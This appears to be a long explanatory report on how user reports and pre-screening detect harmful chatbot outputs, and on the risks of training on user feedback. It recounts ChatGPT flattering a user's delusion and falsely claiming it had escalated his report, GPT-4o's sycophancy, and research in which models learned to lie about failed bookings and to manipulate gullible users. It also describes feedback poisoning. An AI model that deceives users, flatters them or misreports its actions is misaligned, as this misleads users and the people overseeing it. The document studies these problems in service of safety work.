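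In other cases, the user believes a false answer and so doesn't report it at the time. A landlord who asks how much notice he must give a tenant and gets the wrong figure may discover the mistake at a tribunal four months later. By then he may have deleted the conversation, and the tribunal case is more urgent to him than reporting the error.

Users may rate a conversation favourably even when the chatbot misleads them. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined Claude conversations for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for such distortion more favourably than others. Their ratings remained favourable when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company that treated a thumbs-up as proof of safety would therefore classify some seriously harmful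 conversations as safe.

Privacy is another obstacle. To report an answer about an affair, an illness or a debt, the user has to show the conversation to the company's staff, and many people would rather leave the answer unreported.

A person in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge the answer, let alone report it. Friends and relatives might recognise the danger, but they usually can't see the conversation.

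### Allan Brooks and the report that went nowhere

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he came to believe was revolutionary. ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged the belief. Brooks lost confidence in the theory when he took it to Google's Gemini, which rated it as almost certainly false. If he had been asked for feedback before then, he might well have praised ChatGPT's responses.

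Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). After realising what had happened, Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the matter for internal review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to file such a report.

Post-hoc flagging depends on users like Brooks, who recognised the harm and wanted the company to know about it. A less persistent person might have accepted ChatGPT's assurance, but Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support team directly and received several automated replies before reaching a person.

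Adler then tested whether software could have spotted the problem on its own. He took classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional wellbeing and ran them on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% as affirming that he was special.

One transcript can't show how many harmless conversations the same classifiers would flag. An encouraging writing tutor might also score highly for agreement. But a provider could look for high scores that persist over days, which would be a much stronger warning than one flattering message. The provider could also fix the reporting route simply by connecting the chatbot to a real reporting tool, or by training it to direct users to the form and admit that it can't send reports itself.

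### Allegations in the Raine lawsuit

Detecting a harmful output is useful only if it leads to action. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

The parents also allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with a confidence score above 90%. They say the flags became more frequent over time, but no system ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help. These allegations are not court findings.

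OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death, arguing in its November 2025 response to the suit that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. However, on the day the family sued, the company had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

If the family's account of the flags is accurate, the classifier had already produced many, so a better one would not have been enough. The company would have needed a rule for what to do after a flag. A report from Adam himself would have added little, and it's hard to imagine why he would have sent one.

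### Provider review where users stay silent

Providers that review outputs after release can find conversations that users would never report, as Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment system did with misuse of Claude. These reviews can also show how large the unreported problem may be. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

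No company could have staff read all of these conversations carefully. At five minutes per person, that would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The provider therefore needs software to choose the most urgent cases, and must accept that it will miss some. The provider can also let the model respond to many of the others immediately, for instance by offering a crisis line.

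OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, its systems send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account or refer the most serious cases to the police. At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of the conversations.

Mistakenly referring a user to the police can do far more damage than mistakenly refusing a request. A novelist drafting a kidnapping scene might lose a few minutes to a wrongful block, but a wrongful referral could bring officers to their door. Precision therefore matters more for referrals than for an ordinary filter, and a person should review the context before the company contacts anyone. Waiting for near certainty is also dangerous, because the company may have the only warning a potential victim would get.

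Another option is to alert someone who knows the user. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may notify the parents. The parents' role is then somewhat like that of a bystander who sees a public post. The alert works only if the family has already linked the accounts, and it could put a teenager at risk if the parents are the cause of the distress.

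The provider can also end a conversation, but this is a poor response to a crisis. When Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive chats in August 2025, it instructed them not to use it if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Cutting off a user who is sending threats may protect the service, but a frightened teenager who loses the conversation in the middle of the night may have nobody else to talk to.

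All these methods require the provider to have access to the conversation. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, there is no provider to see the conversation or receive a report.

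## False and coordinated reports

People also report outputs that are neither harmful nor wrong. Some do so by mistake, as when a reader reports a correct medicine dose because it differs from the one on an old packet. Others know that an output breaks no rule but disagree with it and want it removed. A few coordinate false reports to get acceptable content taken down. A clearer reporting form might prevent the dose mistake, but it wouldn't stop an organised group, whose leaders can tell members which box to tick.

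### What a report reveals about motive

A company usually can't tell a user's motive from the report alone. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, call flags "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video app, users reported a post with one click and could neither give a reason nor withdraw the report. Other sites offered menus of reasons, but a user still couldn't mark a video as disturbing yet worth keeping. YouTube had to make that judgement itself about a graphic 2009 video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests, and kept it as newsworthy despite many flags.

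People also flag posts as a prank, to hurt a business rival or to get revenge for a quarrel elsewhere. Facebook once removed a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders* that showed two men kissing, after several users reported it as graphic sexual content. It later restored the picture and apologised. Those users may have misunderstood the rule, objected to gay couples or acted together, and their reports would have looked the same in each case.

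Even proof that reports were coordinated doesn't show whether they are false. In 2007 a group of bloggers began "Operation Smackdown", a campaign to flag pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism. They published step-by-step instructions, playlists of targets and a Twitter feed with a video for the day. Many participants may have believed the accusation, and YouTube removed some of the videos. A platform that discovers such a campaign still has to watch the videos to know which complaints are right.

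### The network in Vietnam

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that coordinated false reports against activists and other critics of the government (Meta, 2021). To get Facebook to remove their targets' accounts, the operators sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts.

The operators' most common complaint was impersonation, and many of them faked the evidence for it. They set up fake accounts, changed the name and gender to resemble an activist, and then reported the activist's real account as the fake. A reviewer would find two similar accounts and have to work out which was genuine. The operators also advertised abusive services in their profiles and kept changing their methods to avoid detection.

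Meta had removed another Vietnamese group, "E47", that July. E47 mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to Pearson's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* reports, however, that Vietnam's government said the accounts removed in the December case belonged to "anti-state" elements.

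The case is good evidence that people will put sustained effort into false reporting, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the number of complaints is not a measure of how many activists lost their accounts.

### Copyright complaints in Albania

A more recent case began in the summer of 2026, during protests in Albania against a €1.4 billion luxury development on a protected stretch of coast. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes dozens of incidents in which platforms removed posts or restricted and disabled accounts connected to the protests. The group, which tracks online censorship, found that most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and new accounts that activists opened after a suspension were attacked too.

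According to Babel's *Dozens of Instagram accounts blocked in Albania amid protests*, users received copyright strikes for material they said was their own. Copyright is an attractive pretext because American law can expose a platform to damages if it leaves material online after a valid notice, which gives the platform a reason to remove material before investigating. Repro Uncensored reports that in at least one Albanian case, the person who filed the complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts.

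Meta acknowledged on September 4 that it had wrongly removed some accounts, and it restored some of them. But SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* notes that Meta did not say how many accounts were affected, what caused the mistakes or whether abusive reports contributed. In the Media and Information Agency's *Qeveria nuk ka asnjë rol dhe kapacitet teknik për çaktivizimin apo kufizimin*, the Albanian government denied any role. CEETV concluded that the evidence justified scrutiny of possible coordinated abuse but did not show who was behind it. The paid complaints are the strongest evidence of an organised attack, though they may explain only some of the removals.

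### How much evidence a report provides

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is harmful once someone has reported it. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful. A user who sees a harmful output reports it 5% of the time, and a user who sees a harmless one reports it 0.1% of the time. After one report, the chance of harm is:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.05}{0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 4.8\%$$

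The report has made harm almost 50 times as likely, but about 20 of every 21 reported outputs are still harmless. A second independent report multiplies the odds by 50 again:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 50 \times 50 = \frac{2{,}500}{999}$$

These odds correspond to a chance of about 71%. But the second report adds nothing if it comes from someone who simply copies the first reporter. Even the first report is worthless as evidence if it comes from a group that picks its targets regardless of whether they are harmful.

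| Reports | Independent users | One user and people who copy that user | A group that ignores whether the output is harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

A platform that treats three reports from one group as independent will be almost certain that a harmless output is harmful.

The platform rarely knows which column applies. Suppose campaigns target one output in 10,000, harmful or not, and always send two reports. An output with two reports of unknown origin then has only a 2.5% chance of being harmful, because a harmless output is about 100 times as likely to get both from a campaign as from two independent users. A small amount of organised abuse can therefore make the number of reports a very poor guide to whether an output is harmful.

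People who see an output and don't report it also provide evidence. The 71% figure assumes that only two people saw the output. If 100 people saw it and two reported it, the chance of harm falls to about 1.8%, since at a 5% reporting rate a harmful output would draw five reports on average. Crawford and Gillespie warn that silence is hard to interpret because a user may be offended but not bother to report, or may think reporting is useless. The 5% rate allows for such users, but a platform that overestimates this rate will mistake their silence for approval.

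If an output has a 4.8% chance of being harmful, removing it at once is worthwhile only if leaving up a harmful output would do about 20 times as much damage as removing a harmless one. Adversaries make immediate removal harder to justify because they choose what to report. A false reporter may target the only footage of a police beating, which would be a much greater loss than an average holiday video.

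### Weighting reporters by their record

A platform can give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate. Suppose a careful user reports 5% of harmful outputs but only 0.01% of harmless ones. One report from this user raises the chance that an output is harmful to about 33%, compared with 4.8% after a report from the ordinary user. A report from someone who flags harmless and harmful outputs equally often leaves it at 0.1%.

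The platform has to check some reports to learn these records, but it can't check them all. Tschiatschek and colleagues designed an algorithm, Detective, for this problem in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017). Detective selects a small number, $k$, of news stories for an expert to review, and the platform blocks those the expert judges fake. The aim is to minimise how many users see a fake story before the platform blocks it.

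For each user, Detective keeps a range of plausible accuracies, which is wide for a newcomer and narrower for someone with a long record. It draws a value at random from each range and uses those values to estimate which stories are fake. After the expert's verdict, it updates the ranges and repeats the process.

The random draws sometimes lead Detective to choose a story because of a newcomer's flag. If it always followed users already rated as reliable, it would never learn whether the newcomer was reliable too. But a check used to learn about a newcomer can't be used on the story most likely to be fake. In experiments on a public Facebook dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that the platform needs to learn users' accuracy to use their flags effectively.

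An adversary can build a good reporting record and then exploit it. Someone who correctly reports 95 obvious spam posts and then falsely reports five activists still has an accuracy of 95%. The platform could keep separate records for spam and political speech, but each user's records would then contain fewer reports. Weighting reports by past accuracy also disadvantages a person who has never reported anything and now finds a fake nude of herself. For severe harms, a newcomer's report should still reach a reviewer quickly.

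### Finding linked accounts

To stop one group from looking like many independent users, a platform can search for accounts that share a device or internet connection, send reports at the same time or repeatedly report the same targets. If two users each reported 20 posts chosen at random from a million, they would have an average of 0.0004 posts in common, so ten shared targets would be strong evidence of a link. Real users don't choose at random, though, so the platform has to allow for overlap on posts that many people see.

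Timing alone is weak evidence of coordination, because a video of a murder might also attract 500 reports in ten minutes. Students in one dormitory may use the same internet connection and independently report the same threat. Coordinated reports can also be correct, as when a charity asks its supporters to report a real scam. The safest response is therefore to count linked reports as one and still review the output.

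Finding links also requires the platform to collect data about people who report, which may discourage victims who want to stay anonymous. Removing fake accounts is not enough either, because the Vietnamese operators also used authentic ones. Matching the text of complaints is becoming less useful because a language model can reword the same complaint many times.

### Human review before removal

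If a person must confirm a violation before the platform acts, reports alone can't remove an output, however many there are. But staff must still review every false report. With the rates in the Bayes example, a million private answers, each read by one user, would produce about 50 correct reports and 999 incorrect ones. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 17 hours.

Suppose 100 people send 100 false reports each. The queue grows to more than ten times its original length, and staff need another 167 hours to clear it. Even if reviewers reject every false report, the campaign has delayed the correct ones, and a harmful post may get most of its views in the meantime. A platform can limit the delay by capping how many reports one person can place in the priority queue, but the cap would also slow a victim reporting 200 abusive messages.

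Human review matters most before a platform disables an account, because the owner loses every post and may lose the usual way to complain. In a 2026 case about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, stressed due process for people who lose accounts as well as for targets of abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve qualified staff in deciding appeals, but software can still make the first decision.

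### Trusted flaggers and protected accounts

A platform can also prioritise reports from organisations it expects to report accurately. In 2014, YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers" who could flag up to 20 videos at a time, including the counter-terrorism internet unit of London's Metropolitan Police. Crawford and Gillespie took this as a public acknowledgement that a flag's value depends on who sends it.

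Under the DSA, national regulators award trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of platforms and report carefully. Platforms must give these organisations' reports priority but still decide each case themselves. A regulator can suspend or withdraw the status if an organisation's reports prove unreliable. This arrangement gives platforms reports from experts, but a victim who reports without an organisation's help may wait longer. Giving priority to reports from the police is also risky in a country whose government wants to silence its critics.

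Journalists' groups have proposed similar priority for likely targets of false reports. After the Albanian removals, the European Federation of Journalists and its partners called for a rapid channel to give journalists and media organisations priority human review and a reasoned decision. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage the saga continues* notes that the European Media Freedom Act already requires very large platforms to engage with media outlets before removing their editorial content.

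Protection for media outlets would have helped few of the Albanians who lost accounts. Albania is outside the EU, and CEETV found that most of the known targets were activists, civic groups and politicians, not established news organisations. A platform could extend the protection to anyone documenting a protest, but then propagandists could claim it too.

### Suspending people who abuse the report button

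The DSA also requires online platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded reports, then stop processing their reports for a reasonable time. The platform must consider how many unfounded reports the person sent, what share of the total they were, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended.

These conditions protect people who make honest mistakes. They also limit the rule's effect on a large campaign, because if 2,000 people send one false report each, nobody sends them frequently. Meta's removal of the Vietnamese network went further by treating the accounts as one operation, which requires evidence that they worked together. A lower threshold for suspension would catch more abusers, at the risk of silencing someone who faces constant harassment and sometimes reports the wrong message.

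### What an adversary gains under each design

Under post-hoc flagging, adversaries can use false reports to suppress true or useful outputs that other people want to see. Under pre-screening, they try to evade the filter instead. If they succeed, they get a harmful output for themselves and may share it.

An adversary has more to gain by changing what a chatbot tells other people than by getting a private answer deleted, which affects only the person who reported it. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that a regulator has banned a space heater because it catches fire. The manufacturer's employees could each ask about the heater and report the answer as false. If the provider responded by blocking the claim, later customers would not receive the warning. The false reports could also affect future versions of the model if the provider trained on them.

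Pre-screening has the same weakness when user reports determine what the filter blocks. StopNCII can't check the pictures behind its hashes, so someone could submit the hash of a news photograph. A platform that blocked matches without review would then stop other people from posting the photograph. The provider needs to verify a report before turning it into a rule for every user. In the heater case, one employee could check the regulator's list in a minute, no matter how many complaints the manufacturer's staff had sent.

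## Which design gives better training data

Pre-screening gives a provider a more complete and consistent record, but the provider can see what harm an answer does only after releasing it. Reports describe some of that harm, but training on them directly is risky because people often reward answers that mislead or flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

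### What each design records

A filter that checks every output gives each one a score by the same standard, including those it passes. The provider can use the scores to see whether risky answers become more common after a model update, or to find every answer that fell just below the threshold for blocking. But the scores reflect the filter's mistakes, such as confusing venom pharmacology with poison-making.

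Reports can include facts missing from the output, such as who really answers a phone number that a chatbot invented for an airline. But they cover only released outputs that someone chose to report.

A provider can start without records from either design, as Anthropic does when it trains classifiers on synthetic examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve those classifiers.

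### Selective labels

Both records have selective labels, which means that an outcome is known only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets out the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, when doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

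Suppose a health chatbot writes 10,000 answers about medicine doses, and its filter blocks 1,000 of them.

| | Answers | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Released and reported | 54 | 9 | 45 |
| Released, not reported | 8,946 | 81 | 8,865 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 9,710 |

The provider can see how many answers are in each row, but it learns which are harmful only among the 54 it reviews after a report. About 17% of those 54 are harmful, compared with 2.9% of all answers. If the provider assumes unreported answers are safe, it will estimate that 0.1% of released answers are harmful, when the true figure is 1%. The filter's precision is 20% and its recall is 69%, but the provider can't calculate either from these records.

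Training a new filter on the same records can make matters worse. If the provider labels every blocked answer as harmful, it trains the new filter to repeat the old one's 800 mistakes. If it leaves blocked answers out, the training data may lack an important subject, such as children's doses if the old filter blocked everything about them. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the rare cases that resemble the missing ones, but here there would be no such cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the data include every relevant fact about each case.

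An AI provider is better placed than a judge because the blocked answer still exists. A pharmacist can read it and say whether the dose is wrong. But the provider can't know what would have happened, such as whether a parent would have given the dose or checked the packet first. If a filter blocks the request instead, there is no answer to read, though the provider could usually generate one privately for review.

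### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

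A small invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Let $P$ be the primary score for an answer, $U$ the score from user ratings and $w$ the weight on user ratings:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

A candid answer to someone who plans to quit their job scores 0.7 on $P$ and 0.4 on $U$. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. When $w$ is 0.2, the candid answer has the higher combined score, 0.64 to 0.58. Raising $w$ to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.66 to 0.58, although the candid answer's lead on the primary signal, $P$, is unchanged.

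OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. Still, other evidence makes the explanation plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

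Replacing users' ratings with a more careful standard may not fully solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes preferred the response more likely to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

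User feedback thus contributed to the failure and also helped to reveal it. Using it as a reward pushed the model towards agreeable answers without anyone asking why people liked them. Staff also took user feedback as a warning, which led them to examine a type of behaviour that no test covered.

### Training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions

Meta has published a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

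| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye too early and sometimes repeated it in reply after reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

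Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of heart reactions. But what users like is a poor guide to safety, and the model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

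Meta was more cautious in a later paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a model for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers concluded that models that predict users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. One reason was that users rarely rate a clarifying question but often rate the final answer, which favours long answers over questions. A chatbot that asks how old a child is before suggesting a dose would get little credit for asking. The developers still used the predicted ratings as an extra score when choosing among several candidate answers.

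### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied whether such training could produce worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, other language models played the users it talked to and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The settings were therapy-style talks, travel bookings, advice about harmful acts and political questions.

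Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A company that trained a model to minimise user reports would create the same incentive, because a traveller who believes the lie won't report it until they reach the airport.

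In another test, only some of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Their backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

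Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to change the therapy conversations, even at 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The researchers simulated all the users and decided what those users would reward. They acknowledged that their setup for advice about harmful acts was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial systems. The models are also old and small, although the researchers got similar results with a version of Gemma 2 more than three times as large.

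### Noise in ordinary feedback

Most user replies to an answer contain no feedback. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise.

Praise can also mislead a model in training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on this praise would reward the model for complying with jailbreaks.

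Correct refusals have the opposite problem. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, even when the chatbot explained why it was refusing. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons, while other answers won 36%. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests, so the refusals may not account for the whole gap.

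Refusals are not the main source of complaints in ordinary chat, though. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise. The bias matters more for a safety filter, which has to learn from the small share of conversations where refusing may be right.

Even identifying feedback is hard. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label each message in fully annotated conversations as praise, complaint or neither, it was right only 55% of the time. Newer models may do better.

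### Separating helpers from trolls

Some users give false feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to remove it before training a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. They divided messages with known labels among simulated users, about ten per user. Half the users were helpers who labelled every message correctly, and the rest were trolls who usually reversed 80% of their labels.

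The best method for most kinds of troll split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared the classifier's predictions with users' labels in the part left out. After repeating this for every part, it discarded all labels from users who disagreed with the predictions too often. For other users, it removed only the labels that disagreed.

Looking at a user's whole record helps because one disagreement could easily be a classifier error. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time. It will disagree with about 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a troll's. After one disagreement, the chance that the user is a troll is about 77%. If 7 of a user's 10 labels disagree, the chance is over 99%.

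The table gives the final classifier's error rate for these trolls and for "gaslight" trolls, who submit only subtle unsafe messages and label them all as safe.

| What the researchers removed | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Individual suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Every false label, using the known answers | 8% | 5% |

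Judging users as well as labels removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls but did more harm than good with gaslight trolls. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the subtle unsafe messages, so the classifier could not learn that the gaslight trolls were wrong. Someone who coaxes harmful answers from a chatbot and praises each one is acting very similarly to a gaslight troll.

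Ju and colleagues also ran a test on 527 messages from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Again, a method that considered the user's other messages identified bad messages better than one that judged each message alone. This test looked for bad messages rather than false ratings, so it only partly confirms the main result.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a user can deliberately give feedback that trains a model to make false claims or write insecure code for other users.

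### Expert labels for random samples

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to have experts judge random samples of both blocked and released outputs. To estimate the total number of harmful outputs, the provider gives each harmful one in the sample a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{harmful}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{harmful in sample}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

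In the dose example, suppose pharmacists review 150 of the 1,000 blocked answers and 150 of the 9,000 released ones. They find 30 harmful answers in the blocked sample and 2 in the released sample. Each of the 30 represents about 6.7 harmful answers, for a total of 200, and each of the 2 represents 60, for a total of 120. The estimated recall is 200 out of 320, or about 63%, fairly close to the true 69%. But if the released sample had contained one more harmful answer, the estimate would have been 53%. The provider should therefore review many more released answers, perhaps 1,500, so that each harmful one represents only 6.

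Random sampling works poorly for very rare harms, as with Utah's weekly sample of prescriptions. The provider can sample high-scoring outputs more often and adjust the sampling weights to correct for this, but it will probably still miss a harm that the filter scores near zero.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested such an audit on AI-generated video. Fifty people judged 790 short chunks without seeing the prompts or the automatic labels. The chunks included 150 that an automatic labeller had marked as harmful and 150 that it had passed, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole set. The judges agreed strongly about which chunks to withhold. Their labels supported the study's main result, that a system that chose when to check let through 3.1 frames after harmful content began, compared with 39.1 for a similar number of random checks.

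The audit measured how well an existing check worked, not whether training on the audit labels would produce a better one. The judges also didn't need specialist knowledge, whereas few members of the public could spot a wrong dose.

Audits should use several reviewers for each output. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a Meta experiment in which three people judged which of two chatbot answers was more engaging. Training a reward model on their judgements raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71% on cases where all three reviewers agreed. The improvement didn't show when the developers tested the model against one reviewer's labels, where accuracy stayed at 59%. Training on one randomly chosen label per case worked just as well as training on unanimous ones. If the same is true of judgements about harm, a provider could save money by using single labels for training and paying for several reviewers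 only in the audit. But the developers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### Silent trials and natural experiments

A silent trial, like Anthropic's shadow deployment of its weapons classifiers, records a new filter's decisions on live traffic without acting on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same approach for software that controls computer networks, and advises operators to continue the trial until the predicted risk is stable across conditions.

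A silent trial, in which a new filter flags answers without blocking them, can partly solve the selective labels problem. Suppose a new dose filter would block 300 of the 9,000 answers that the old one releases. Users still receive those 300, so the provider can see which ones they report and have pharmacists review them all. But the provider can't learn the consequences of the 1,000 answers that the old filter still blocks without releasing some of them, which might be acceptable for mild profanity but not for weapons instructions.

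Kireyev studied some refusals without deliberately releasing anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev compared these cases in existing logs to estimate how refusals affect whether people continue the conversation. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with precise enough data, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points.

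A provider could use the same method to study corrections or reports. It would work only for borderline requests, because if the model always refuses a request, there is no answered case to compare. The method also assumes the matched requests have no hidden differences, such as a jailbreak phrase that affects both the model and the user.

### Asking for reasons

A provider should learn more from a reason than from a rating, but tests of this idea have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes after showing it the complaint, and tested whether training on the rewrites helped. Using the content of complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

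Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reached a more favourable conclusion about user feedback. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve them with or without simulated user feedback. The simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With real users' complaints, the share rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

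The results for planted errors are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong. For real complaints, an AI judge decided whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The judge's decisions also agreed only weakly with a human check. Only 47.9% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error in the original recipe.

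The study also found that, in the real conversations where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A provider that relies on a language model to decide which reports are useful may therefore discard some of the best ones.

### Reports for discovery, experts for labels

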